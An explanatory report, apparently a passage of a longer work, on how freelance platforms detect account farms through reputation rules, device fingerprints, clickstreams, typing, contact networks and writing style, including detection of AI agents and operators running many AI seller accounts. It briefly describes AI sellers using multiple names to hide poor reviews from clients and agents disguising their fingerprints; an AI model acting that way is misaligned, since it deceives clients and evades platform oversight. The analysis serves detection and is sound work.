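If everyone trusted newcomers, a player could cheat, change names and cheat again, earning 2 per round while an honest player earned 1, and cooperation would collapse. To prevent this, established players can cheat newcomers, who must cooperate anyway to earn trust. If nearly all partners are established players, an honest newcomer gets –1 in the first round and 1 in each later round.

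An established player who cheats gains 1 extra point in that round, but then has to start over under a new name and loses 2 points in the next. Someone who refuses to accept the dues gets 0 from then on, because established players never begin to cooperate with them. With these payoffs, honesty is worthwhile for anyone who expects to play more than two rounds.

This convention is inefficient because honest newcomers suffer for what others did under discarded names. But Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation in a large group. The proof assumes that players sometimes make mistakes. Otherwise, they could trust newcomers and threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone cheated. Since players do make mistakes, someone would soon trigger that threat by accident.

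Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to treat newcomers better. The first is an entry fee, which makes a new name expensive but keeps out people who can't afford it. Freelancer.com similarly requires sellers to keep a minimum balance before they can bid, and it can demand more from those it considers risky. The second is to give each person a single name that they can't replace, which is close to Upwork's account for life. Upwork's first example of misusing multiple accounts is avoiding or hiding poor feedback.

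The model helps explain why the newcomer in the earlier example makes so little, although clients also avoid new sellers because they can't tell how skilled those sellers are. It fits AI sellers imperfectly, because players in the game choose to cheat, whereas an AI may do bad work while trying to do good work. New names would still be useful to such an AI, because a bad review of one account is evidence about every account the same AI runs, and separate names hide this from clients. But the operator would have to pay the dues on each account. At the loss of $696 per account estimated earlier, starting a thousand accounts would cost about $700,000.

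### Four hard cases

The rules are aimed at a person who secretly opens a second account. Other arrangements are harder to judge, partly because "person" in "one account per person" can mean either the named account holder or the operator who runs the account.

Two freelancers who live together can each have an account. Prolific's *Are multiple accounts per household allowed?* confirms this but lets only one member of a household take part in any given study. It defines a household as everyone who shares an internet address, including at work or school, so two colleagues could count as one household. Upwork's explanation of its one-account rule has no comparable provision for households, so it is unclear whether housemates may bid for the same job. Housemates can also break a rule by accident. Sharing a PayPal account can lead to a hold on Prolific, and answering a client's message from the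 other person's account violates Upwork's ban on account sharing. If one of them does all the work and runs both accounts, a single operator is using two legal identities.

An agency with fifty AI workers behind one profile has no duplicate accounts, because it has one seller account and one owner who is responsible for the work. Upwork now provides a way for AI agents to help run such an account. The agency would have a problem if it presented the fifty AIs as staff. Upwork's agency members are freelancers with accounts, so each AI would need a profile in the name of a person who doesn't exist or doesn't do the work. It is less clear how much the agency has to tell its clients. The disclosure label in Upwork's trial applied to proposals, messages, job posts and invitations, which, according to ConductAtlas, were the things an agent might draft for other users to see. Finished work isn't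 on that list, so a client could know that an AI wrote the proposal and still expect a human to design the logo.

If a thousand unrelated people use the same AI model, none of their accounts is a duplicate, because each has a different holder and operator. Their work may look very similar, but a platform that treated similar work as proof of a common operator would punish people for using popular software. Researchers on Prolific would still object if a thousand participants copied their answers from one model, because they would be paying a thousand people for something close to one respondent's opinion. Prolific therefore needs a rule against AI answers as well as a rule against duplicates.

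The rules are harder to apply if one company runs all thousand accounts, finding the jobs, doing the work and keeping most of the income. The accounts still belong to different people, but the company is effectively the operator. Upwork forbids account owners to let anyone else log in and work for them. It can also flag an account for sharing an approved automation key across users without authorization. But an owner who uses the company's AI through the official connection and confirms each proposal looks much like any other customer of an AI service. The rules don't set a share of the income or a level of control at which the owner stops being the real seller.

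A rented account breaks the rules even if the operator has only one. A thousand rented accounts would pass a check that counts legal identities, because a real person with real documents opened each one and owns no other. This is why the platforms also ban sharing. The difference between renting and subcontracting is still unclear. On an Upwork fixed-price contract, a freelancer may pass the work to someone else and keep part of the fee. This seems to be allowed if the freelancer handles the client and the subcontractor never logs in. If the subcontractor does everything and the freelancer contributes only a name, it amounts to renting, but the client may see no difference.

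Renting accounts also makes the operator dependent on their owners. Freelancer.com holds the named individual responsible for all activity on the account, and makes wire transfers only to a recipient who matches the identity documents. The income from a thousand rented accounts would so go first to a thousand people, any of whom could keep it, and the operator would be unlikely to get help from the platform.

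## Linking accounts by device and network

An operator who rents a thousand accounts may still log in to all of them from the same few computers. The platform can detect this by comparing the information each account's logins reveal about the device and its internet connection.

### From a login to a possible link

A *device fingerprint* is a set of browser, hardware and software traits that together help recognize a device. A browser sends some of these traits, including its name and version, with every page request. The request also comes from an IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection and gives a rough location.

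A script in the page can measure other traits, such as the screen resolution, the time zone and the number of processor cores. It can find out which fonts a computer has by displaying text in each font and measuring the text's size. It can also make the browser draw a picture with letters, curves and overlapping shapes. Computers with different graphics hardware and software produce slightly different pixels, and this "canvas" test is among the most informative. A browser also lists the encryption methods it supports when it opens an encrypted connection, and this list differs between programs.

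The platform stores these traits with the account. It can also turn them into a hash, a short code that is quick to look up, but a browser update changes the hash completely. To recognize a device months later, the platform has to compare the traits one by one and tolerate some differences.

The comparison produces a score for how strongly two accounts appear to be linked. If both use Windows, the score hardly rises, because so many people use it. A shared rare combination of fonts raises the score a lot, and a difference in something that seldom changes lowers it. The platform then decides what to do at each score. For example, it might ignore a weak link, ask for identification after a stronger one, and send the strongest to an investigator.

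Freelance platforms describe the data they collect in their privacy notices. Upwork's *Privacy Policy*, in a version from 2023 or early 2024, lists IP addresses, unique device and app identifiers, the browser, the operating system and approximate location. It says Upwork may use device identifiers to identify users, and that Upwork and its partners collect similar information to detect fraud. GlobalHire's *Privacy Notice*, from a platform for project work, adds the time zone and hardware identifiers, such as a phone's serial number on the mobile network. SproutGigs' *Privacy Policy* mentions location, device type and how often a person visits. None of these notices explains how the company scores a possible link between accounts, so they show what data a platform could compare but not how accurately it does so.

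### How much a trait reveals

Researchers measure identifying information in bits. If a fraction $p$ of devices have a certain trait, finding that trait on a device gives

$$I = -\log_2 p$$

bits of information. Each bit halves the number of devices it could be. A trait that one device in 1,024 has carries 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

A trait shared by one device in 1,024 provides 10 bits of identifying information. On a platform with a million devices, it would narrow the search to about 977. A second, equally rare trait would narrow it to about one if the two are independent, meaning that a device with the first trait is just as likely as any other to have the second. Together, the two would then provide 20 bits, roughly enough to single out one device in a million.

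Traits often aren't independent. Suppose that one device in 1,024 has an unusual screen resolution, and one in 1,024 has a certain graphics chip, but half the devices with that resolution also have that chip because a popular laptop combines them. Once the platform knows the resolution, the chip adds only one bit. The total is 11 bits, which leaves about 488 candidates. In general,

$$I(a, b) = I(a) + I(b \mid a)$$

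where the last term is the information in trait $b$ for someone who already knows trait $a$.

A combination of browser traits can also reveal something that no single trait does. *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (Eckersley, 2010) gives the example of a browser that has Flash, a then-common plugin for video and animation, but doesn't return the list of fonts that Flash normally supplies. Neither fact is unusual alone, but together they show that the user has installed a program to block Flash, which few people do.

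A trait's *entropy* is the average information it contains. *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (2020) gives figures for about 4.1 million fingerprints that work out to 9.2 bits for a canvas picture, 8.7 for the list of plugins and 6.7 for the list of fonts. Browsers have since largely dropped plugins, so the plugin figure would be lower now.

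### How many browsers are unique

Eckersley, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, invited people to a website that tested their browsers. Over about three weeks in 2010, the site collected fingerprints from 470,161 browsers, and 83.6% of them were unique in the sample. The fingerprints carried at least 18.1 bits of identifying information on average. The true figure may have been higher, because a sample of that size can't show more than 18.8 bits even if every browser is different.

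A larger study found far less variety. Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018), in *Hiding in the Crowd*, put a fingerprinting script on the weather and political news pages of one of the 15 most popular French websites. They collected 2,067,942 fingerprints in six months, each with 17 traits. Only 33.6% of the fingerprints were unique, including 35.7% of those from personal computers and 18.5% of those from mobile devices.

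Part of the difference comes from who was sampled. People who visited Eckersley's site cared about privacy and many had probably customized their browsers, whereas the French visitors were checking the weather forecast. Browsers were also dropping the plugins that had made many computers stand out. *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019), a survey of the field, describes a simulation in which simple changes such as removing plugins lowered the uniqueness of desktop fingerprints by 36%. A larger sample also makes it more likely that any given device shares its fingerprint with another.

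In a more recent sample of US users, *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024) found that about 60% had a unique fingerprint. This matches the accuracy advertised for FingerprintJS, a widely used fingerprinting library, but according to the study, the share might be lower in a larger sample. None of these studies tested freelancers, who may be easier to tell apart than the French visitors because most paid digital work requires a computer and a designer's computer tends to have unusual fonts.

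Fingerprints also change. Of 8,833 people who returned to Eckersley's site after more than a day, 37.4% had a different fingerprint at least once. Some had probably changed it on purpose, since the site told them how unusual their browser was. Eckersley wrote a simple program to guess which earlier fingerprint a new one came from, and 99.1% of its guesses were correct.

Changes in a browser's fingerprint matter most to a freelance platform when it has closed an account and the same person returns. If the new account appears two months later, the browser has probably been updated, so an exact comparison would miss the connection. A looser comparison would find it but would also match more unrelated people. A change doesn't necessarily help the person hide, because Gómez-Boix and colleagues found that a fingerprint shared by many devices is likely to become unique if one of its traits changes.

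*Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024) counts four large studies of browser uniqueness and notes that they looked only at whole fingerprints or single traits. A platform can use their data on how rare a fingerprint is to estimate how often unrelated accounts will match by chance. The platform also needs to know how often two accounts with the same operator match, but it can't learn this from these studies because an operator may use several devices.

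### Five hundred billion pairs

A *false match* is a link between accounts that in fact have different operators. Even a very accurate system produces many of them on a large platform, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. For $n$ accounts, it is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a system that wrongly links one in a million unrelated pairs creates about 500,000 false links.

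If one operator ran a thousand of those accounts from a single computer, the accounts would form 499,500 pairs. Even if the platform found every pair, about half of all its links would be false. A link this unreliable would be a reason to look more closely at two accounts, but a poor reason to close them.

A false-match rate of one in a million is realistic for a system that looks for identical fingerprints on personal computers, and may be too optimistic. The largest group of identical computers in the French sample had 1,394 members, which form about 971,000 pairs. That group alone would give a rate of one in 1.7 million, and the smaller groups would add to it. The rate is much higher for phones. Their largest group had 13,241 identical fingerprints, or almost 88 million pairs, so a system that treated a match as proof would link one in every 360 pairs of phones.

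The platform can reduce the problem by requiring a second signal to match. If the second signal is independent of the first and matches by chance in one pair in 1,024, the 500,000 false links fall to about 490. The internet connection is an obvious choice. According to Eckersley, a fingerprint with 15 to 20 bits almost always identifies a browser if the website also knows which network it uses.

The exception Eckersley mentions is a workplace that installs the same software on every computer. The machines then share both a fingerprint and a connection, so the two signals aren't independent. Eckersley found evidence of this at 2,585 internet addresses, where cookies (small files that a website stores in a browser) showed that what looked like one computer was probably several. Coworkers who freelance in the evenings on company laptops could therefore look like an account farm. Housemates who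 share a laptop are even harder to distinguish from one, because different people are using the same device.

A platform can also reduce false matches by making fewer comparisons. If it compares each new account with a million existing ones, it can expect one false match per new account. If it compares each new account only with the 10,000 it has recently closed for serious violations, it can expect one false match per hundred new accounts, but it would miss a farm whose accounts are all still open.

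Investigators can then examine the remaining links by asking for documents, reading the user's explanation and considering evidence from typing, writing or shared payment details. But they can't check every link if the system produces too many. At five minutes each, 500,000 false links would take almost 42,000 hours, or more than a year's work for 20 people, whereas 490 would take about 41 hours. True links from a large farm take much less time per link, because an investigator can review its thousand accounts as one group. The group's size also helps distinguish a farm from a family sharing a computer, since a thousand unrelated freelancers don't share one.

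### Recognizing AI agents

Fingerprinting can also help a platform tell whether software is operating an account. Several 2026 studies tested this on AI agents that browse the web.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up decoy websites and sent twelve tools to them, including six AI agents. Some agents ran on the researchers' own computers and others on rented machines in a data center. The researchers also visited the sites themselves. They then trained a program to identify whether each of 1,370 visits came from a human or a tool, and which tool.

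| Information used | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Internet address and network | 59.6% |
| Start of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser traits | 93.1% |
| Everything together | 99.3% |

The network signals worked well for cloud agents but poorly for agents on the researchers' computers, which shared an internet connection and often used the same browser a person would. Browser traits distinguished most of these agents too. A large caveat to the near-perfect result is that all the human visits came from two Linux computers. Real freelancers use many kinds of computers, some of which may resemble an agent's.

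*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a better sample of people, comparing seven AI agents with 56 students who used their own computers. With browser fingerprints alone, its program reached an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Most of the program's mistakes involved three agents that had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same computer. Adding data on typing, scrolling and mouse movements removed the errors.

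The two studies seem to disagree about how much a browser reveals. A likely reason is that Fayolle and colleagues recorded some traits that Wang and colleagues didn't, such as which permissions the browser grants to websites. Agents set these differently even on the same machine. But Wang and colleagues' finding that, apart from such details, a fingerprint mostly describes the computer is more important for linking accounts. It means the fingerprint changes when the same AI moves to another machine and stays the same when a different AI uses the same one.

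*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that combined network signals with the way agents interact with a page. The program distinguished six types of agent, three traditional web crawlers and humans without error. This took time, because it could observe the agents' behavior only as they used the site. The network signals were more useful at the beginning of a visit.

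These results are about types of agent, but a platform that limits each person to one account needs to identify the operator. Two accounts that both use ChatGPT's agent may belong to different customers. If one seller in ten used the same agent, knowing that an account uses it would provide only 3.3 bits of identifying information, far short of the 20 needed to single out one account in a million. Detecting the agent would be even less useful to a freelance platform that allows some AI assistance, since using the agent wouldn't be a violation.

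### When the sellers run in a data center

An operator with a thousand AI sellers would probably rent computers for them, and the easiest way to set those up is to copy one. The copies would have the same fonts, screen size and graphics, which is the kind of match a platform looks for. They would also stay alike unless somebody changed them, while people's computers become more different as their owners install things.

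The cloud agents in the tests had conspicuous device characteristics. In Fayolle and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's agent always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, a combination that no other tool had. Wang and colleagues found the same values in their own tests. The cloud version of Skyvern, another agent, reported 32 cores.

A thousand accounts with the same fingerprint are strong evidence of a farm if one operator built the setup they run on, but they may be a thousand separate customers if an AI company built it and rents it to the public. False matches could therefore become more common as more honest freelancers use cloud agents. Upwork's official connection for AI assistants may avoid some of this confusion by tying each assistant to an account. But an assistant that doesn't open a web page gives the platform fewer browser traits to compare, so the platform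 would have to rely more on the login and other evidence.

The internet address is another clue, because few people submit proposals from a data center, but it isn't dependable. A commercial service that rates addresses attributed 88% of those used by ChatGPT's agent to hosting companies, but only 2% for the standard cloud version of an agent called BrowserUse and 1% for Skyvern. Some honest freelancers also appear to connect from a data center, such as those using a privacy service or their employer's network. A platform that blocked all such addresses would therefore miss some agents and turn away some honest freelancers.

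An operator can alter the signals a device sends, so a platform can't assume that different fingerprints mean different computers. But the platform can detect the change if the signals don't fit together. In 2010, Eckersley found 378 browsers that identified themselves as iPhones but had Flash, which iPhones didn't support. Fayolle and colleagues found the same weakness in current AI agents. Features meant to make an agent less noticeable often made it easier to detect because they created combinations of traits that real browsers rarely have. The researchers expect both sides to keep adapting, and several of the agents changed during the few months of the study.

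Keeping a thousand devices different from each other and consistent over time also costs money, for the machines and their maintenance. The newcomer in the earlier example makes a profit of $56 a month when clients accept 80% of its work. If a separate, believable device cost $30 a month, the operator would lose more than half of that profit on every account, including those the platform never suspected.

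## Linking accounts by behavior, writing and shared contacts

Accounts run by the same AI, or the same few people, may act alike even if each account has its own separate device. A *behavioral fingerprint* is a pattern in timing, typing, navigation or writing that helps a platform recognize who or what runs an account. The platform can also compare the people each account deals with.

Most research on these methods is about social networks, where people create fake accounts to send spam or sell followers. The results don't transfer easily to freelancing, because an AI seller may do exactly what honest sellers do.

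### What an account clicks on

A *clickstream* is a record of what a user clicks on a website and when. *You are How You Click* (Wang, Konolige and colleagues, 2013) proposed using clickstreams to find fake accounts. *Clickstream User Behavior Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and its results in more detail. Renren, a large Chinese social network, gave the researchers the clickstreams of 5,998 ordinary users and 9,994 accounts it had banned as fake.

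Ordinary users on Renren spent 76% of their clicks looking at photos, while fake accounts spent 41% of theirs sending friend requests. About 70% of the fake accounts' visits lasted less than 100 seconds. Renren limited how many requests an account could send in a day, so operators logged in, used up the limit and moved on to the next account.

The researchers' program turns each user's clickstream into a sequence of actions and pauses, such as "profile, short pause, friend request". It counts the short sequences that each user repeats, measures how much these counts differ between each pair of users, and sorts the users into about 100 clusters. Staff then verify a few hundred honest users by hand. The program labels any cluster that contains one of them as normal and the rest as suspicious. With 500 verified users, it wrongly flagged 0.7% of all honest users and missed less than 4% of the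 fakes.

Renren later ran the program on a million users, and it flagged 22,000, including a group of spammers who put their advertising text inside pictures, where Renren's text filters couldn't read it. Renren didn't disclose how many of the 22,000 were fake. If the program made mistakes as often as it did in the test, about 7,000 of them were honest users.

A similar trial at LinkedIn, a professional network, is closer to freelancing. The program flagged about 1,700 of the 4,000 accounts that the security team already suspected, and found 200 more. Many of the suspected accounts it didn't flag had strange profile details, such as unusual names or occupations, but their clicks looked ordinary.

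An AI seller's clicks could look ordinary too, since it searches for jobs, sends proposals and delivers files like any other seller. Wang and colleagues estimate that a fake account on Renren could stay hidden only by limiting itself to about ten clicks a day on the activities that spammers need. That limit would severely restrict a spammer, but the newcomer in the earlier example sends only about seven proposals a day. A seller who uses Upwork's official connection for AI assistants may hardly click at all. Two accounts in the same cluster behave alike, but that is weak evidence that they have the same operator.

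### Accounts that act in step

Accounts are more likely to have a common operator if they keep doing the same things at the same time. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which Facebook used to look for this pattern. In one case, 450 accounts advertised diet pills by uploading photos in bursts from a small set of internet addresses. A random group of 450 ordinary accounts uploaded photos at scattered times from many addresses. The researchers think operators work in bursts because they pay for machines by the hour and their customers set deadlines.

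SynchroTrap records the account, the time and the object of each action. The object might be a page that the account "likes" or the internet address it uses. Two accounts' actions match if they have the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. If $A$ and $B$ are the actions of two accounts over a week, their similarity is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of matches divided by the total number of actions, with each match counted once. Two accounts that each take ten actions, eight of which match, have a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links all pairs above a certain similarity and puts accounts that are connected through a chain of links into one group. To avoid punishing honest users, Facebook acted only on groups of more than 200 accounts.

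In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 groups totaling more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and judged over 99% of the accounts malicious. About 1.9 million had escaped the company's other defenses. The researchers don't report how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. It would not have caught an operator with fewer than 200 accounts.

Many of the accounts it caught belonged to real people. Among those that installed harmful apps, Facebook classified only 28.6% as fake, while 64.3% had real owners who had lost control of them through malware or deception. This is encouraging for a freelance platform, because a rented account also has a real owner and an outside operator.

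The paper also derives an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one object without SynchroTrap linking them. For a week divided into one-hour periods, the formula gives about $10^{49}$ accounts, so the limit offers no practical protection.

A freelance platform could compare which jobs accounts bid on, but popular jobs draw so many proposals that many honest freelancers will match on any one of them. Two accounts that bid on the same 40 jobs within an hour of each other look more suspicious, although two translators with the same languages and job alerts might do this too. An operator also has a financial reason to keep its accounts from bidding against each other. The platform might learn more from accounts that all go silent for the same three hours, which could happen if their operator's server failed. But it would have to rule out an outage at an AI company that serves thousands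 of separate customers.

### Typing rhythm

People differ in how long they hold down each key and how long they pause between keys. *TypeNet* (2020) presents a neural network that turns a typing sample into a list of numbers, so that two samples from the same person give similar lists. In a test with 1,000 people, its *equal error rate* was 4.8%, meaning that when it was set so the two error rates were equal, it accepted 4.8% of impostors and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. The rate was only slightly higher with 100,000 people. *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* (2023) reports better results on the same typing data with a newer type of network.

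An error rate of 4.8% is low enough to help check whether the same person is still using an account, but much too high for finding duplicate accounts, since comparing one new account with a million others would produce about 48,000 false matches. Typing is therefore most promising as evidence that an owner has rented out an account. If the person who answers clients types differently from the person who registered, the platform has a reason to investigate.

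An AI has no typing rhythm of its own, so a platform can learn from its keystrokes only that software produced them. Detecting a person who types with an AI's help is harder. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) used a version of TypeNet to tell whether people had composed a text themselves or with assistance. The model was right up to 86% of the time when the training and test data came from the same collection, but only 64% to 67% of the time for people who weren't in its training data. New people join a freelance platform every day, and most are allowed to use AI anyway.

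### Who deals with whom

A platform can also draw a network of its accounts, with a line between any two that have dealt with each other. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, a method for finding fakes in such a network. The method assumes that fake accounts can easily befriend each other but have few friends among real people.

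SybilRank starts by giving points of "trust" to a few accounts that staff have verified. In each round, every account passes all its points to its contacts in equal shares. The trust of account $v$ after round $i$ is

$$T_i(v) = \sum_{u} \frac{T_{i-1}(u)}{d(u)}$$

where the sum covers all of $v$'s contacts $u$, and $d(u)$ is the number of contacts that $u$ has.

The following example has the same structure as one in the paper. Five accounts are real and four are fake. Ana is friends with Ben, Cara and Dev. Dev is also friends with Cara and Eli, and Eli is friends with Ben. The only link between real and fake accounts is Eli's friendship with Fake 1. Fakes 1, 2 and 3 are all friends with each other, and Fake 4 is friends with Fakes 2 and 3. Staff have verified Ana and Ben, who start with 324 points each.

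| Account | Contacts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final points per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 324 | 162 | 144 | 153 | 131 | 43.7 |
| Ben | 2 | 324 | 108 | 108 | 78 | 93 | 46.5 |
| Cara | 2 | 0 | 108 | 90 | 102 | 92 | 46.0 |
| Dev | 3 | 0 | 108 | 162 | 123 | 144 | 48.0 |
| Eli | 3 | 0 | 162 | 90 | 126 | 90 | 30.0 |
| Fake 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 30 | 54 | 18.0 |
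| Fake 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Fake 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Fake 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 |

In the first round, Ben gives 162 points each to Ana and Eli. Eli passes a third of his 162 to Fake 1 in the second round, and Fake 1 starts to spread it among the other fakes in the third. But Eli is the only real account with a fake contact, so the fakes have just 98 of the 648 points after four rounds. SybilRank then divides each account's points by its number of contacts, because accounts with many contacts collect more points whether or not they are real. All five real accounts finish above all four fakes.

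SybilRank has to stop early because, if the rounds continued indefinitely, every account would end up with the same 27 points per contact. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts, so even a huge network needs relatively few.

Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, tried SybilRank on its 11 million users. Staff inspected samples from the bottom of the ranking and found that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake, so inspectors using the ranking found about 18 times as many fakes per account checked. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell to about 50% and then to 10%. The fakes that ranked higher had made friends with many real people.

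### Strangers who hire each other

The obvious way to apply SybilRank to a freelance platform is to link each client and freelancer who have completed a contract. SybilRank's main assumption is that fakes have few links to real users, as was true of most fakes on Tuenti. This fails for any account that makes money, because each sale to a real client creates such a link. An AI seller with 40 satisfied clients would look real, and a thousand such sellers run by one operator would never need to deal with each other.

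Honest newcomers, however, would rank near the bottom because they have few or no contracts. Tuenti had the same problem with new users and left the newest ones out of the ranking. A freelance platform could do that too, but then it could not catch new duplicate accounts before they became established.

Using contracts also creates a technical problem, because nearly every contract links a client to a freelancer, whereas friendships can link any two users. If no contract linked two accounts of the same type, trust points would move from clients to freelancers in one round and back in the next, and would never settle. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues assume a network without this division. A platform could probably fix the problem by letting each account keep some of its points in every round.

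SybilRank would work better against an operator that also runs client accounts and uses them to leave good reviews for its own sellers, because the operator's accounts would have many contracts with each other and few with real people. SybilRank could therefore help protect the review system, but it would be a poor way to enforce a limit of one account per person.

The assumption has also failed on social networks. *Uncovering social network Sybils* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) found that fake accounts on Renren acted together even when they had no ties to each other. At Facebook, SynchroTrap caught accounts installing harmful apps, and SybilRank placed 80% of them in the lowest quarter of its ranking. But some of the accounts that uploaded spam photos ranked high, probably because the spammers preferred accounts with many real friends. A rented freelance account with years of honest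 work would have the same advantage.

Later methods try to handle fake accounts that have real contacts. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) also uses users' negative feedback. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and lets less trust flow through them. In tests at Tuenti, Íntegro was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank, according to Boshmaf (2016). *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a method Facebook can use on new accounts, based on whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond.

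Declined proposals and disputes would be the nearest equivalents on a freelance platform. But an honest newcomer who wins one bid in 50 is also turned down 49 times. A competent AI seller would get good feedback from its clients, so these methods would mostly catch AI sellers that do bad work, whether or not they have duplicate accounts.

### Writing style

Freelancers write a lot on the platform, including profiles, proposals and messages to clients. *Stylometry* identifies authors by their writing style. *Doppelgänger Finder* (Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, 2014) used it to find people with more than one account on forums where criminals traded goods such as stolen credit cards. As on freelance platforms, members were strangers who relied on each other's reputations, and the rules prohibited duplicate accounts.

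The program measures features such as punctuation, common short words and sequences of letters. It ignores lists of products, because two sellers of the same goods would otherwise appear to write alike. For every account $A$, it learns the styles of all the other accounts and then estimates how likely each of them is to have written $A$'s texts. If $A$ and $B$ belong to the same person, it should attribute many of $A$'s texts to $B$ and many of $B$'s to $A$. The score for a pair is the product of the two probabilities:

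$$S(A,B) = P(A \to B) \times P(B \to A)$$

For example, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 give a score of 0.06, far above the threshold of 0.004 that worked best on the forums. Two strangers with probabilities of 0.01 each would score 0.0001.

To test the program, the researchers looked for people who had used the same email address on two German forums. This gave them 28 known pairs among 179 accounts. The program found 82% of the pairs, and 85% of the links it made were correct.

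They then ran it on a single forum, Carders, and checked the results by reading the members' messages. The twelve highest-scoring pairs all appeared to be duplicates. Many shared an instant messenger number, and one member had asked the administrators to restore a banned account. One lower-scoring pair were two business partners who visited each other's homes and shared their accounts. Carders' own duplicate detector, which relied on cookies, had missed some of the pairs found by comparing writing.

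Some members used duplicate accounts to return after a ban. Others used them to keep risky goods separate from their main business, or built up an account's reputation to sell it.

This program would produce far too many false links if a freelance platform used it to search all its accounts. It made four false links among about 15,900 unrelated pairs, or roughly one in 4,000. At that rate, comparing every pair among a million accounts would produce about 126 million false links. The program is more useful for checking a small group of accounts that the platform already suspects for another reason.

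The program also needs about 4,500 words from each account. Of the 4,899 newest members of Carders, only 23 had written that much. A freelance account would reach that total much sooner, with 30 proposals of 150 words each, which the newcomer in the earlier example sends in less than five days. But proposals may be harder to tell apart than conversation. When the researchers tried to identify authors within each forum, they had less success with public posts, which resembled advertisements, than with private messages.

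Comparing different kinds of text is harder still. In *Blogs and Twitter Feeds*, a program choosing among 15 authors identified 93% correctly from their blogs and 98% from their tweets. When it was trained on the blogs and tested on the tweets, it got only 25% right. An adapted version of Doppelgänger Finder raised this to 89%. This suggests that a platform should compare proposals with proposals and messages with messages, or use a method designed to compare different kinds of text. *Hi Doppelgänger* (Pennekamp, Henze and colleagues, 2019) adapted the approach to short comments on news sites and found preliminary signs of duplicate accounts.

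### Whether copies of one model give themselves away

All of these stylometry studies dealt with human authors. If an AI writes an account's proposals, much of the style comes from the model, which other people also use.

AI models have recognizable writing styles. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). They trained a program on most of the answers, and it identified which chatbot wrote the rest 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer barely affected its accuracy, so much of the evidence was in the choice of words. The program was still more than 90% accurate after another AI had rephrased or translated the answers.

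The program did much worse when all the answers came from one model. The researchers generated text from Llama 3.1 with different sampling settings, which affect how the model chooses each word. The program told two settings apart at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two operators who ran the same model with different settings would therefore be very hard to distinguish by style. The study didn't test whether the program could recognize operators by the instructions they give a model, such as those about tone, prices or past work. Such instructions might make an operator's accounts resemble each other more than other users' accounts.

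Models also differ in their judgments. *Machine individuality* (2026) compared how ten models rated words on 14 scales. The models largely agreed, but each deviated in its own consistent way. On platforms that pay people for ratings or opinions, an AI's answers may therefore reveal which model it is, even if it writes no text.

Researchers disagree about how similar AI answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Its best-known example is that the models' metaphors about time fall into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined the evidence and found that the metaphors didn't fall into two groups, and that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. They also object that the original study judged how similar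 answers were by comparing them with answers to unrelated requests. Any two answers to the same request will have a lot in common, and this explained much of the effect, though not all of it.

A freelance platform could easily make the same mistake. Two proposals for a bakery's logo will both mention bread, whoever wrote them. To tell whether they are unusually similar, the platform should compare them with other proposals for the same job. Prompting can also make two accounts sound different even when they share a model and an operator.

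### Honest freelancers who use the same model

Even a perfect test for which model wrote a text would not identify who operates the account. Suppose a platform has a million sellers and a fifth of them write with the same model. If one operator runs a thousand of those 200,000 accounts, an account flagged by the test has a 0.5% chance of being the operator's. If only 2% of sellers used the model, the chance would be 5%, and 95% of the accounts closed on this evidence would belong to other sellers.

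The real shares are uncertain, but the earlier findings on Freelancer.com cover letters suggest that many honest sellers write with AI. Style would be much better evidence against an operator that had trained its own model, because few honest sellers would write the same way.

Writing style and other signals may not be independent, so combining them may help less. A popular AI agent may give all its customers the same browser, similar clicks and similar prose. Two honest customers would then match on all three signals, and the second and third matches would add almost no evidence that one person runs both accounts.

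A fairer test compares suspected accounts with those of other customers of the same AI service. Honest customers will share traits that come from the service, but they are much less likely to share an invented work history or to keep bidding on the same jobs within minutes of each other for months.

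## How well account farms have been detected

Platforms have many ways to link accounts, but it is hard to say what share of farms they catch. They can count the accounts they have closed, but not the farmed accounts that remain open because they haven't been identified.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to farms. *Recall* is the share of all farmed accounts that the detector flags. In symbols,

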